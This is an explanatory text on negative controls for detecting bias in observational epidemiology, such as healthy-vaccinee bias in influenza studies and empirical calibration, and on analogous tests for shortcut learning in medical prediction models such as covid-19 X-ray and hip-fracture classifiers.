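Invariance methods detect unstable associations by comparing hospitals, but epidemiologists often have records from only one health system and want to know whether an association in them is causal. Data on the exposure (the treatment or other factor under study) and the outcome are not enough to tell, because a hidden common cause can produce the same association as a real effect. A negative control is an extra variable for which outside knowledge rules out a causal effect. If the analysis still finds an association with it, something other than a causal effect produced that association and may also have produced the one under study.

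Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised the term "negative control" in epidemiology in 2010. They took the idea from laboratory practice (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, *Negative controls and how to use them*, 2026). A biologist may repeat an experiment without its key ingredient. If the reaction still occurs, something else must be causing it, such as contamination.

### Control outcomes and control exposures

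Let X be the exposure, Y the outcome and U a hidden confounder. A control can replace either the outcome or the exposure:

- **Association under study:** X ← U → Y, and perhaps also X → Y.
- **Negative control outcome W:** X ← U → W, with no causal path from X to W.
- **Negative control exposure Z:** Z ← U → Y, with no causal path from Z to Y.

A valid negative control meets two conditions. First, the exposure must not affect a control outcome, directly or indirectly, and likewise a control exposure must not affect the outcome. Second, the control must share the sources of bias of the variable it replaces, which for confounding means that the same hidden causes act on both.

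The algebra for a control outcome is the earlier formula for P(Y | X) with one change:

P(W | X) = Σᵤ P(W | U = u) · P(U = u | X)

X does not appear in the first factor because it has no effect on W. If X and W are linked only through U, W can vary with X only if the distribution of U also varies with X. An association between X and W therefore means that exposed and unexposed people differ in U.

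A control exposure needs more care because, if X affects Y, Z can be associated with Y through the path Z ← U → X → Y, even when U has no other influence on Y. Analysts therefore have to hold X fixed, as *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* specifies. *Undersmoothed LASSO Models for Propensity Score Weighting and Synthetic Negative Control Exposures* (2025) suggests looking only at unexposed people.

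Suppose doctors at hospital A also order a second harmless test, for 60% of frail patients and 20% of the others, and that frailty is the only link between the two orders. Among patients without the original blood test order, 13.8% of those with the second order die, compared with 10.7% of those without it. The second test cannot affect survival, so the difference must come from confounding. But the ratio is only 1.3, far below the ratio of 3 for the blood test, partly because few patients without a blood test order are frail, and partly because frailty multiplies the odds of the blood test by 81 and the odds of the second test by only 6. The 2025 paper defines a class of controls for which these odds are proportional, so that the pattern of confounding is at least similar.

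### Influenza vaccine before the influenza season

For years, cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, found that older people vaccinated against influenza were about half as likely to die in winter as those who were not. But influenza accounts for only about 5% of winter deaths (*Mortality benefits of influenza vaccination in elderly people*, 2007), so even a perfect vaccine could not halve the total.

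In *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006), Lisa Jackson and colleagues in Seattle followed 72,527 people aged 65 and older over eight years and compared vaccinated with unvaccinated people before, during and after each influenza season. The vaccine cannot prevent influenza deaths when there is hardly any influenza, so they used deaths before the season as a negative control outcome to test for bias. The table gives relative risks (the risk among the vaccinated divided by the risk among the unvaccinated) with 95% confidence intervals.

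| | Before the season | During | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death from any cause | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) |
| Pneumonia hospitalisation | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

Vaccinated people had a 61% lower risk of death before the vaccine could have helped them, probably because healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated. Jackson and colleagues concluded that this bias was large enough to explain the whole association during the season. Earlier studies that made the same comparison in winter could therefore have reported a large benefit even if the vaccine prevented no deaths.

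Adjusting for recorded diagnoses made the estimates worse, moving the relative risks further from 1 in every period. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* found the same effect of adjustment among about 140,000 older people in Manitoba, and the apparent benefit was again largest before the influenza season. A plausible explanation is that diagnosis codes record chronic illnesses, which are a reason to get vaccinated, but miss the frailty of people who are too ill to visit a clinic.

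Dividing the relative risk during the season by the one before it does not remove the bias. For deaths, this gives 0.56 / 0.39 = 1.44, which would mean that the vaccine raised mortality by 44%. The bias evidently fades with time, perhaps because the sickest unvaccinated people die early and leave a healthier group behind. If it faded at a steady rate and the vaccine had no effect, the relative risks during the season would be about √(0.39 × 0.74) = 0.54 for death and √(0.72 × 0.95) = 0.83 for pneumonia, close to the observed 0.56 and 0.82. This interpolation is too crude to reveal a real reduction of a few per cent.

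*Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, a systematic review, describes two objections to using off-season deaths as a control. Nichol and colleagues noted that vaccination is common among frail people, which counts against the idea that the unvaccinated are a terminally ill minority. Hak and colleagues suggested that some influenza circulates in the months around the season and that its effect on mortality can last for months. But influenza circulating before the season should produce a weaker association then than during the season, and the Seattle association was stronger before the season. The review also cites an analysis by Wong and colleagues in which the off-season benefit disappeared when they used an instrumental variable, a source of variation in vaccination that resembles random assignment.

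*Effectiveness of influenza vaccine in the community-dwelling elderly* (2007) used a different control and found no sign of bias. It pooled 18 cohorts with 713,872 person-seasons of observation, and vaccinated people were half as likely as unvaccinated people to die during the influenza season. Hospitalisations in summer did not differ between the two groups, according to Science News' *Fueling a Flu Debate*. This is weak reassurance, because the Seattle figures suggest that a control measured months later, on a different outcome, can miss a bias that affects winter deaths. In Seattle too, pneumonia hospitalisation after the season was nearly the same in both groups, although the difference in deaths before the season was very large.

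Researchers have also used the off-season control to improve an analysis. According to MDedge, a medical news outlet, a 2008 study in The Lancet led by Michael L. Jackson at first found that vaccinated people had a 40% lower risk of pneumonia before the influenza season. That difference almost disappeared after the researchers accounted for frail and sick people. *Effect of influenza vaccination on hospitalizations*, a study of Kaiser Permanente members in Northern California, treated the association before the season as a baseline and measured how much stronger it became when influenza arrived. It estimated that the vaccine prevented 12.4% of hospitalisations for pneumonia and influenza at ages 50 to 64, and 8.5% at 65 and older. It found no significant effect on hospitalisations for injuries, which the vaccine cannot prevent. These estimates are far more believable than a halving of all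 deaths, but they depend on the bias staying constant as the season begins.

### Falls at hospital A

At hospital A, patients with a blood test order are three times as likely to die as patients without one. Suppose an epidemiologist wants to know whether the order itself is harmful but cannot observe frailty. Falls in hospital can serve as a negative control outcome, because ordering the test cannot cause a fall but frailty makes one more likely. Assume that 20% of frail patients and 5% of other patients fall.

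Of 2,000 patients at A, 680 have an order. Among these, 108 of the 540 frail patients and 7 of the 140 others fall, a total of 115 (17%). Among the 1,320 patients without an order, 12 frail patients and 63 others fall, a total of 75 (6%). The risk ratio is 2.98, but it would be 1 if patients with and without an order were comparable.

The ratio for death is also 2.98, so dividing it by the ratio for falls gives 1, which is correct because the order has no effect on death. If ordering the test had cut every patient's risk of death by a fifth, the ratio for death would have been 2.38, and the division would have given 0.8, which is also correct.

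The division works because frailty quadruples both risks, from 10% to 40% for death and from 5% to 20% for falls. Let k be the factor by which frailty multiplies a risk, p₁ the share of frail patients among those with an order (0.79), and p₀ the share among those without (0.045). The ratio that confounding alone produces is

[1 + (k − 1) · p₁] / [1 + (k − 1) · p₀]

The risk among patients who are not frail cancels out, so a rare control outcome can produce the same ratio as a common one, as long as k matches. The table keeps the risk of a fall at 5% for patients who are not frail and varies it for frail patients.

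| Frail patients who fall | Risk ratio for falls | Ratio for death divided by ratio for falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 5.0 | 0.6 |

A harmless test still appears to raise the risk of death by 70% if the control depends too weakly on frailty, and appears to prevent 40% of deaths if the control depends too strongly on it. All three versions of the control show that the comparison is biased, but only one measures the bias correctly, and the records do not show which one.

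Whether the correction works also depends on the scale. In absolute terms, an order for the test is associated with 22 more deaths and 11 more falls per 100 patients. Subtracting the second figure from the first would leave 11 excess deaths per 100 that the test did not cause. Subtraction would work, and division would fail, if frailty added the same number of percentage points to both risks. Pairing a control outcome with a control exposure can relax the requirement of equal strength, but it requires other assumptions.

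At hospital B, where doctors order the test regardless of frailty, 9.5% of patients fall whether or not they have an order, so the control correctly indicates no confounding. At hospital C, where frail patients are less likely to have an order, patients with an order have fewer falls (6.9% against 11.9%) as well as fewer deaths.

### Calibration with many controls

Finding one control that matches the outcome so well is difficult. Martijn Schuemie and his collaborators instead use dozens of controls to estimate how far off an analysis tends to be when there is no effect. They require only that each control has no causal effect, and do not check whether it shares the confounders of the association under study. They assume that a large enough set will reflect the range of bias.

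*Interpreting observational studies* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2014) first shows that ordinary significance tests can perform badly. A p-value is the probability of an estimate at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect and chance is the only source of error. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 5% of negative controls, here drugs not believed to cause the outcome, should therefore appear significant. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues repeated published drug-safety analyses on new data, then applied the same designs to negative controls. In a cohort analysis of liver injury, 17 of 34 control drugs (50%) had a significant association. In two analyses of gastrointestinal bleeding with different designs, 33 of 46 (72%) did.

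Some of the controls for bleeding were poor choices. Six were treatments for ulcers or anaemia, which people prone to bleeding are more likely to take. But even assuming all six produced false alarms, more than two-thirds of the remaining drugs did too.

The calibration works with logarithms of relative risks, so that no effect corresponds to zero. For control i, let yᵢ be the estimate, sᵢ its standard error and θᵢ the bias that would remain in an infinitely large study. The model is

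yᵢ ~ N(θᵢ, sᵢ²) and θᵢ ~ N(μ, σ²)

where N(a, b) is a bell curve with mean a and variance b. The controls give estimates of the average bias μ and its spread σ. For a new estimate y with standard error s, the calibrated p-value then comes from

z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + s²)

An ordinary test is the special case in which μ and σ are both zero. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* states that the formula assumes the bias in the new estimate is exchangeable with the biases in the controls, as if they all came from the same distribution.

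*Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* (October 2026) used 22 control outcomes, of which 10 were significant before calibration and none afterwards. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which two groups develop a disease, averaged 1.023 when there was no effect, and bias alone would place 95% of such ratios between 0.88 and 1.18. These figures imply μ = 0.023 and σ = 0.075.

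Suppose that study had estimated a hazard ratio of 1.15 with a standard error of 0.03 on the log scale. An ordinary test gives z = 4.7 and a p-value of about 3 in a million. The calibrated z is (0.140 − 0.023) / √(0.075² + 0.03²) = 1.45, which gives a p-value of 0.15. More patients would shrink s but not σ, so no amount of data could make a hazard ratio of 1.15 significant in that study.

*Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2018) applied the approach to 17 treatments for depression. The researchers compared the treatments in pairs for 22 outcomes, using four US insurance databases, and produced 17,718 hazard ratios. To make the groups comparable, they stratified patients by propensity score, the estimated probability of receiving one treatment instead of the other given everything on record.

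The 52 control outcomes included ingrowing toenails, which no depression treatment is likely to cause. An antidepressant can still be associated with them if doctors prescribe it mainly to older people, so this control tests whether the adjustment removes such differences between patient groups.

Correcting a confidence interval also requires estimating the error when there is a real effect. The researchers therefore created 156 positive controls for each comparison by adding simulated cases to the 52 negative controls to produce true hazard ratios of 1.5, 2 and 4. They fitted a normal distribution to the errors, with a mean and spread that could vary with the size of the true effect, and adjusted the intervals so that about 95% of them would contain the true value. For stroke among users of duloxetine compared with sertraline, the hazard ratio moved from 1.13 (0.81–1.61) to 1.11 (0.77–1.62).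 The change was small because the controls showed little systematic error in that comparison.

Calibration also made the databases agree better. I², the share of the variation between estimates that exceeds what chance would produce, was below 0.25 for 58% of comparisons before calibration and 83% afterwards. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because when intervals are wider, more of the variation counts as chance and I² falls, even if the estimates are no closer to the truth.

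A comparison with randomised trials is a better test, and the results agreed with four of five trial findings. The exception was bupropion, which caused fewer sexual problems than other antidepressants in trials but was associated with more in three of the databases. In one of these, its calibrated hazard ratio for decreased libido compared with sertraline was 1.43 (interval 1.09 to 1.89). Guidelines suggest bupropion for patients who have sexual side effects on other drugs, so its users may already have had more of these problems. The negative controls, such as toenail problems, probably do not share this source of bias.

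The same failure could occur at hospital A. Suppose an epidemiologist there uses 52 control outcomes in a very large sample, and only five depend on frailty as strongly as death does. The other 47 have no bias. Because these 47 outnumber the five biased controls, the fitted curve has μ = 0.10 and σ = 0.32, and the calibrated p-value for the harmless blood test is about 0.002.

Schuemie and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot confirm the biases come from one distribution, but argue that detecting some bias is better than ignoring all of it. Bots and colleagues reply that calibrated p-values are no more reliable than ordinary ones when this assumption fails, and that calibration makes real effects easier to miss. Citing simulations in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, they add that calibration works best when unmeasured confounding is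 the main concern and the controls share the bias of the association under study. Choosing controls by their likely confounders therefore matters even when there are 52 of them.

### When a control shows an association

An association with a negative control is good evidence that the comparison is biased, if chance is an unlikely explanation and the exposure has no effect on the control. It does not show what caused the bias. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, list selection, measurement error and missing data as possible causes besides confounding. At hospital A, for example, staff might record minor falls more carefully for patients under investigation. Recorded falls would then be associated with the order even if frailty did not differ, while deaths, which staff always record, would be unaffected.

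The association also does not prove that the exposure has no effect, because the figures for falls would be the same even if the blood test at A did save lives.

A negative control may be invalid. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators*, a 2025 drug-safety study, notes that knowledge of side effects keeps changing, so a drug that looks like a valid control now may later be found to cause the outcome. The study used an outcome as a control only if it was not a listed side effect of any drug in the same class. Bots and colleagues describe stricter checks, which also cover textbooks, trials, case reports and animal experiments.

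A negative control may also be unsuitable if it has a strong cause that researchers can only partly adjust for. *Comparing the effectiveness of different vaccines*, a planned study of people with and without autoimmune diseases, uses urinary tract infections as a control instead of fractures, which other vaccine studies had used. Fractures may be strongly associated with corticosteroids, and the available data allow only partial adjustment for those drugs.

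Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. In 43.5% of the papers, the researchers did not specify which type of bias they were looking for. They explained why the control should share the bias in only 4.3%.

### When a control shows nothing

A null result is harder to interpret, because a control can miss a real bias, for example when there are too few events. With 1,000 patients at hospital A, the 95% interval for the falls ratio would be about 2.0 to 4.4, which clearly shows the bias. With 100 patients, there would be only about ten falls, and the interval would run from 0.9 to 10. Because that interval includes 1, an analyst who looked only at statistical significance would find no evidence of bias, even though the comparison is badly biased.

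Asking which biases the interval excludes is more useful. With 1,000 patients at hospital B, the falls ratio would have an interval of about 0.7 to 1.5. That rules out confounding as strong as that at hospital A, but not a bias of 30%. Bots and colleagues recommend that researchers decide before the analysis what they will count as a null result.

A larger sample does not help if the relevant confounder does not affect the negative control. If the epidemiologist at A had chosen an outcome unrelated to frailty, the risk ratio would be 1 in a sample of any size, even though confounding produces the entire association with death. Opposing biases can also cancel. If nurses watch patients with a test order more closely and so prevent some falls, the control could show no association even though patients with and without an order still differ in frailty. Negative controls can also be poor at detecting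 errors that pull estimates towards no effect, such as random misclassification. A positive control, with a known effect that the analysis should find, is better for detecting these errors.

A 2026 study of breast cancer records, *Electronic health record phenotype choice and real-world outcome estimates*, ran 18 negative control tests. Four comparisons for appendicitis had p-values below 0.05, but none remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The researchers rightly warned against concluding that there was no bias. The correction reduces false alarms by requiring stronger evidence from each test, but this also makes a real bias easier to miss, which is the more serious mistake with a negative control.

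Using several controls helps if they agree. If they show bias in opposite directions, averaging them can suggest that there is none. Bots and colleagues mention that, before seeing any results, researchers can rank the controls by how well they meet the two conditions, so that they know which result to trust most.

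## Negative controls for prediction models

At hospital A, patients with a blood test order fall more often than those without one. An epidemiologist would take this as a warning that the order may not be what harms them. The developer of a prediction model, who never claimed that the order causes harm, needs a negative control to find out whether the model's accuracy comes from the patient's condition or from how the hospital produced the data.

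A model is also easier to experiment on than a population. Developers can test it by deleting part of the input, retraining it on different labels or examining the network's internal representation.

| Test | Method | What a failure shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input control | Remove the medical content from the inputs, then train and test on the rest | The data contain another signal that predicts the outcome | Whether a model with the full inputs relies on that signal |
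| Outcome control | Predict an outcome on which the medical content has no bearing | The inputs carry a signal from some other source | Whether that signal affects the prediction of interest |
| Site recovery | Train a second model to name the hospital or scanner, from the inputs or from the representation | Information about the site is present | Whether the disease prediction depends on it |

For a prediction model, a valid control excludes the disease and keeps the shortcut.

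### Removing the disease from the input

In *Rethinking Machine Learning Model Evaluation in Pathology*, Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022) adapted negative controls from epidemiology and proposed two for microscope slides. One is to train a cancer model on only the background of each slide, where there is no tissue. The other is to train and test it on tissue from outside the cancer. Both models should perform poorly. Javed and colleagues report no experiments, and expect the tests to catch prominent confounders but not all of them. The background test is easier to interpret, because tissue beside a tumour can itself be abnormal, so a model that detects cancer from it may be using real biological differences.

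Researchers trained a breast cancer model on 120,112 mammogram examinations from the United States and 16,693 from the United Kingdom. They also trained a network on images that contained only the view markers, the labels at the edge of a mammogram. Even with no breast in the image, this network reached an AUROC of 0.691.

One likely reason is the mix of countries. In the training data, 3% of the US examinations showed cancer, compared with 34% of the UK ones, so any feature that reveals the country also helps predict cancer. The combined test set had 102 cancers in 11,593 US examinations and 590 in 1,880 UK ones. Ranking every UK examination above every US one would give an AUROC of about 0.88 on that set. The full model's AUROC of 0.945 is therefore much weaker evidence that it can detect tumours than it seems.

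This problem was even worse in early covid-19 research. Most studies took all their covid-19 X-rays from one public collection and the other X-rays from elsewhere, so a network could diagnose the disease by recognising the collection. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested this by covering the lungs. They shrank each image until its shorter side was 360 pixels and covered the middle with a black square up to 300 pixels wide, enough to hide about 70% of a square image. They then trained a network to identify which of four collections each image came from, using only the part left visible.

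For each pair of collections, the AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.999. Cropping the images and evening out their contrast barely helped, since the lowest AUROC was still 0.92. A covid-19 model tested on the same mixture of collections could therefore score above 0.9 even if most of the lungs were hidden.

They also tried a stricter design with the lungs covered. They trained the network to separate covid-19 images from two of the other collections, then tested it on the remaining collection and on new covid-19 images. A fair test should now give 0.5. The results were 0.68, 0.62 and 0.36, depending on which collection they left out. The 0.36 is also a failure, though an analyst who checks only for scores above 0.5 would miss it. A score well below chance means that the network is still responding to the source of the image. The collection left out of training in that test consisted of children's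 X-rays, which looked unlike both of the collections that the network had learned to classify as negative.

A similar control for hospital records is to delete the test results and keep only the fact and timing of each order. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which the timing of the order predicted death better than the result did for 68% of the laboratory tests associated with mortality. Successful prediction without the results is harder to interpret than a cancer diagnosis from a blank slide, because the timing of an order reflects medical judgement. It shows that a model could depend on local practice, but the signal may still be meaningful.

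### Covid-19 models at other hospitals

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on complete images and tested them on images from a different source. Their first dataset followed the usual design, with 408 covid-19 X-rays from the public collection and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain.

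Networks trained on the Valencia images also did well on that dataset and badly on the other one. The Valencia images should have been safer training data, because the 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays came from the same region and research team. But the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, over different periods, and these differences were apparently enough to make the networks generalise badly.

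DeGrave and colleagues checked two other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had the same gap, so the size of the network did not cause it. The gap also remained when they counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of covid-19 in it, which makes mismatched definitions of a positive image a less likely explanation.

Invariance methods cannot help when every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another. DeGrave and colleagues point out that the source and the diagnosis are then the same variable, so removing all information about the source from the representation would also remove the information about the disease.

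Good performance at another hospital would not have shown that these models were detecting covid-19. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the chest from front to back or back to front, about as well at the new hospitals as at the original ones. If men are more likely to have covid-19 in both places, a model that uses sex as a shortcut will pass the external test without detecting the disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of covid-19. That goes further than their evidence, which shows that such shortcuts were available at the new hospitals but not how much they contributed to performance there.

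Some tools check for these problems before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses networks that respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast, and checks whether their output separates positive images from negative ones. The output separated them in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes AutoQC, a free tool from 2025 that screens X-rays for differences in features such as positioning and text, and selects images for people to check. Both tools can find only the kinds of difference that their developers anticipated.

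### Hip fractures and the scanner

Badgeley and colleagues predicted local practice from images and then tested whether a disease model depended on it. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, of which 3% showed a fracture. They used the pixels to predict fracture, five patient characteristics and 14 features of the hospital's process. All 20 predictions beat chance. The AUROC was 0.78 for fracture, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 1.00 for the model of scanner.

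Of the 19 other variables, 15 were associated with fracture. The hospital variables known when staff took the X-ray predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve this.

To find out whether the fracture model relied on these variables, the researchers kept the model fixed and changed the test set. They paired each image of a fracture with a fracture-free image that had similar values of these variables. If half of the patients have a fracture at every combination of the variables, a score that reflects only the variables must have an AUROC of 0.5, so a higher AUROC means that the score also reflects other information.

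| Test images without a fracture | Images in the test set | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All available | 5,970 | 0.78 |
| Random selection | 416 | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 416 | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital variables | 411 | 0.52 |

With full matching, the confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 0.58, so the model retained at best a weak ability to detect fractures. Matching on age and sex, a common precaution, would have revealed almost nothing.

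Matching can also make a test harder for any model, since the remaining patients resemble each other. But another hip-fracture model, which Gale and colleagues had developed in Australia, had an AUROC of 0.99 on both random and matched controls, so this is not the whole explanation. It was trained on about twice as many images as the Mount Sinai model, with four times the fracture rate, and it used close-ups of the hip joint at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The Mount Sinai model reduced the entire X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, which may have blurred the fractures. However, the Australian records contained fewer variables for matching, which made that model's matched test easier.

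A model's dependence on patient variables can cause errors even at the hospital that supplied the training data. A radiologist who knows that a patient has had a fall may treat this as separate evidence from the model's score, and so count the fall twice if the score already reflects it. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by multiplying the two sources of evidence as though they were independent, which gave an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from the image and the patient data jointly.

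Laboratory experiments offer tighter control than hospital records, but they have the same problem. *It's easy to fool yourself* (Venugopalan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2019) describes two cases from a collaboration between Google, Harvard and Massachusetts General Hospital. In one, a network was trained to detect spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease of the nerves that control muscles, from microscope images of skin cells. The team had about two million images of cells from 12 patients and 15 healthy people. They tested the network 12 times, each time on one patient and one healthy person whose images were not used in training. It beat chance in every test except the only one in which both people's cells came from the same laboratory.

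This suggests that the network had learned to recognise the laboratory, but a single exception is weak evidence, because those two people's cells may have been unusual. The team could also predict the batch, plate and position on the plate from a general-purpose network's representation of the images, using only wells that held control cells. Those cells had the same role in every batch, so the representation had picked up differences in preparation and imaging.

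The other case was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which kills motor neurons. The team compared neurons that were genetically identical except for a mutation linked to the disease. A model given only the number of cells in each image did about as well as one given 63 measurements of the image, and not much worse than the full network. The team treated cell density as a confounder rather than a real sign of the disease, because maps of the network's attention highlighted empty areas when it correctly identified healthy neurons. Cell death would have left more empty areas in images of diseased neurons instead.

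### Control outcomes and shuffled labels

Falls are a suitable negative control outcome for an epidemiologist at hospital A, but a bad one for judging a prediction model. Hospital A's model predicts death with an AUROC of 0.66 and falls with 0.65. A model based on recorded frailty, which would work at all three hospitals, predicts death with 0.70 and falls with 0.68. The frailty model fails the control by more than A's model because it predicts falls better, and it does so because frailty is part of the patient's condition and causes both outcomes.

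A control outcome for a predictor must reflect local practice but be unrelated to the patient's illness. Few recorded outcomes meet both conditions. The priority of an X-ray order does not qualify, because a suspected fracture is a good reason for urgency. The choice of scanner comes closer, although hospitals may send sicker patients to particular machines.

Researchers can instead manufacture a control outcome. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018), in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, shuffle the real labels in a way that preserves their association with a recorded confounder and destroys everything else. Their restricted permutation test has five steps:

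1. Divide the patients into groups by the confounder, such as young men, young women and so on.
2. Shuffle the disease labels within each group, in both the training and the test data. Each group keeps its original number of cases.
3. Train a new model on the shuffled labels and measure its AUROC on the shuffled test labels.
4. Repeat this many times and take the average.
5. Compare that average with 0.5, and with the AUROC of the model trained on the real labels.

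Within a group, shuffled labels are unrelated to the patients' features. An average AUROC above 0.5 on shuffled labels therefore means that the algorithm can predict labels through the confounder. If the AUROC on the real labels is no higher than is typical for shuffled labels, there is no evidence that the model has learned anything else. In a simulation in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) where the disease had no effect on the features, the real AUROC was about 0.75, in the middle of the shuffled results.

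The researchers applied the test to a phone study of Parkinson's disease, in which participants walked for 30 seconds with the phone's sensors running. People with the disease were older than the others, and age also affects how people walk. The models' AUROC was above 0.81, but the average with shuffled labels was about 0.7. To estimate performance without confounding, they used

corrected AUROC = 0.5 + (observed AUROC − shuffled average) × (s₀ / s₁)

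where s₁ is the standard deviation of the AUROC when labels move only within groups, and s₀ is the standard deviation when they move freely. This gave about 0.66.

The same test can check whether a correction for confounding worked. After the researchers matched patients and controls on age and sex, the shuffled average fell to about 0.5. Weighting the participants to balance the groups reduced the average, but not to 0.5. The result also depends on how finely the researchers divide the confounder into groups. With only two age groups, the test missed much of the confounding because people within each group still differed in age.

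A year later, Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, showed that the shuffled average is a biased measure of the confounder's contribution. They used a linear model with standardised variables: age A, disease Y and a walking feature X. Let a be the association of age with the disease, b the direct effect of age on walking, and d the effect of the disease on walking. The covariance of X and Y is then

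d + a·b

where a·b is the confounder's share. The average covariance after restricted shuffling is instead

(b + a·d) · a = a·b + a²·d

The extra term appears because age predicts walking by two routes, directly and through the disease, and shuffling within age groups preserves both. With a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and d = 0.5, the true share is 0.18, but the shuffled average is 0.36. If age had no direct effect on walking (b = 0), the shuffled average would still be 0.18. The estimate is correct only if the disease has no effect on walking or age is not associated with the disease. The corrected figure of 0.66 for the phone study therefore probably understates how well the models detected Parkinson's disease.

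As an alternative to shuffling, the 2019 paper proposes examining which pairs among the model's score, the disease and age are independent in the test data. Each possible situation produces a different pattern of independence.

| Situation | What should be independent |
| --- | --- |
| The score reflects both disease and age | Nothing |
| The score reflects the disease only through age | Score and disease, among people of the same age |
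| An adjustment has removed age from the features | Score and age, among people with the same diagnosis |
| Matching or weighting has balanced the ages | Age and disease |

On the Parkinson's data, matching produced the expected pattern. Weighting did so in linear tests, but non-linear tests still found an association between age and disease. A third remedy, which subtracted from each feature the part that age predicts, failed because the score still depended on age among people with the same diagnosis.

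These methods need a record of the confounder. If hospital A recorded frailty, its developers could shuffle deaths within the frail and non-frail groups and would get an average AUROC of 0.66, the same as the real model's. That would correctly show that the order predicts death only through frailty. But A does not record frailty, so its developers cannot form the groups.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

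The main objection to site recovery is that a model may contain information that has no effect on its predictions. Take a network whose last layer computes

score = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂

where h₁ measures the cloudiness of the lungs and h₂ reflects the scanner. If w₂ = 0, a second model can read the scanner from h₂, but changing the scanner's effect on h₂ would not change the score. The reverse is possible too. If h₂ varies only slightly, the scanner may be hard to recover, and a large w₂ can still give it a strong influence.

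Recovering the site from the raw inputs is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that some network could learn to identify the site. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the networks that recognised the hospital had been trained to do so.

Nor does a good disease model have to hide the hospital. Pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH in that study that even a perfect detector of pneumonia would tell the two hospitals apart, with an AUROC of 0.67. Analysts can avoid this problem by comparing patients with the same diagnosis. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, define the warning sign as

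I(E; A | Y) > 0

which means that the representation E still carries information about an attribute A among patients with the same label Y. Even this can raise a false alarm if one hospital's pneumonia patients are sicker than the other's.

ShortKit-ML is a free toolkit with more than 20 methods for detecting shortcuts. Its developers tested 12 of them on simulated representations that contained no shortcut, and three falsely reported one every time. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree removed the false alarms. Such false alarms are a reason to run a detector on data without a shortcut before trusting it on data that might have one. On real chest X-rays, three to five of ten methods found signs of the patient's sex in the CheXpert collection, depending on the network, and two or three did in the MIMIC-CXR collection. Finding these signs does not prove that any diagnosis relied on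 them.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, addressed the objection by varying how much a network encodes an attribute and measuring what else changes. They gave a network two outputs that share internal features, one for the disease and one for the patient's age. During training, they strengthened, weakened or reversed the signal from the age output, so that the shared features encoded age to different degrees. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings, for a total of 125.

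They froze each network's features and trained a simple model to predict age from them, to measure how much information about age the features encoded. They also measured unfairness, meaning how much the network's error rates changed with age. If the networks use age as a shortcut, those that encode more information about age should also be more unfair, which would appear as a positive correlation in the table.

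| Training data | Difference in mean age between people with and without the condition | Correlation between encoding and unfairness | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Same, age difference increased | 11.2 years | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Same, ages balanced | about 0 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The most direct support for the objection comes from networks that encoded age equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, but differed in how much age affected their predictions. Performance differed by 1.6% per decade of life when the training ages were balanced, and by 47% when the age difference was increased.

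The acne result is less clear than Brown and colleagues suggest. They conclude that the network's unequal performance across ages did not come from a shortcut, but the correlation of 0.18 is almost as large as the 0.22 they count as evidence of one. The p-values also depend on how many networks they trained, so training more might have changed their conclusion. The method detects a shortcut but does not measure how much harm it does.

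Brown and colleagues also found that a model that detects enlarged hearts used race as a shortcut, with a correlation of 0.47. Some of the alternative networks were fairer and no less accurate. A consortium could run the same procedure with the hospital or scanner as the attribute, and compare error rates between hospitals instead of ages. It would need enough patients at each hospital to estimate those rates well.

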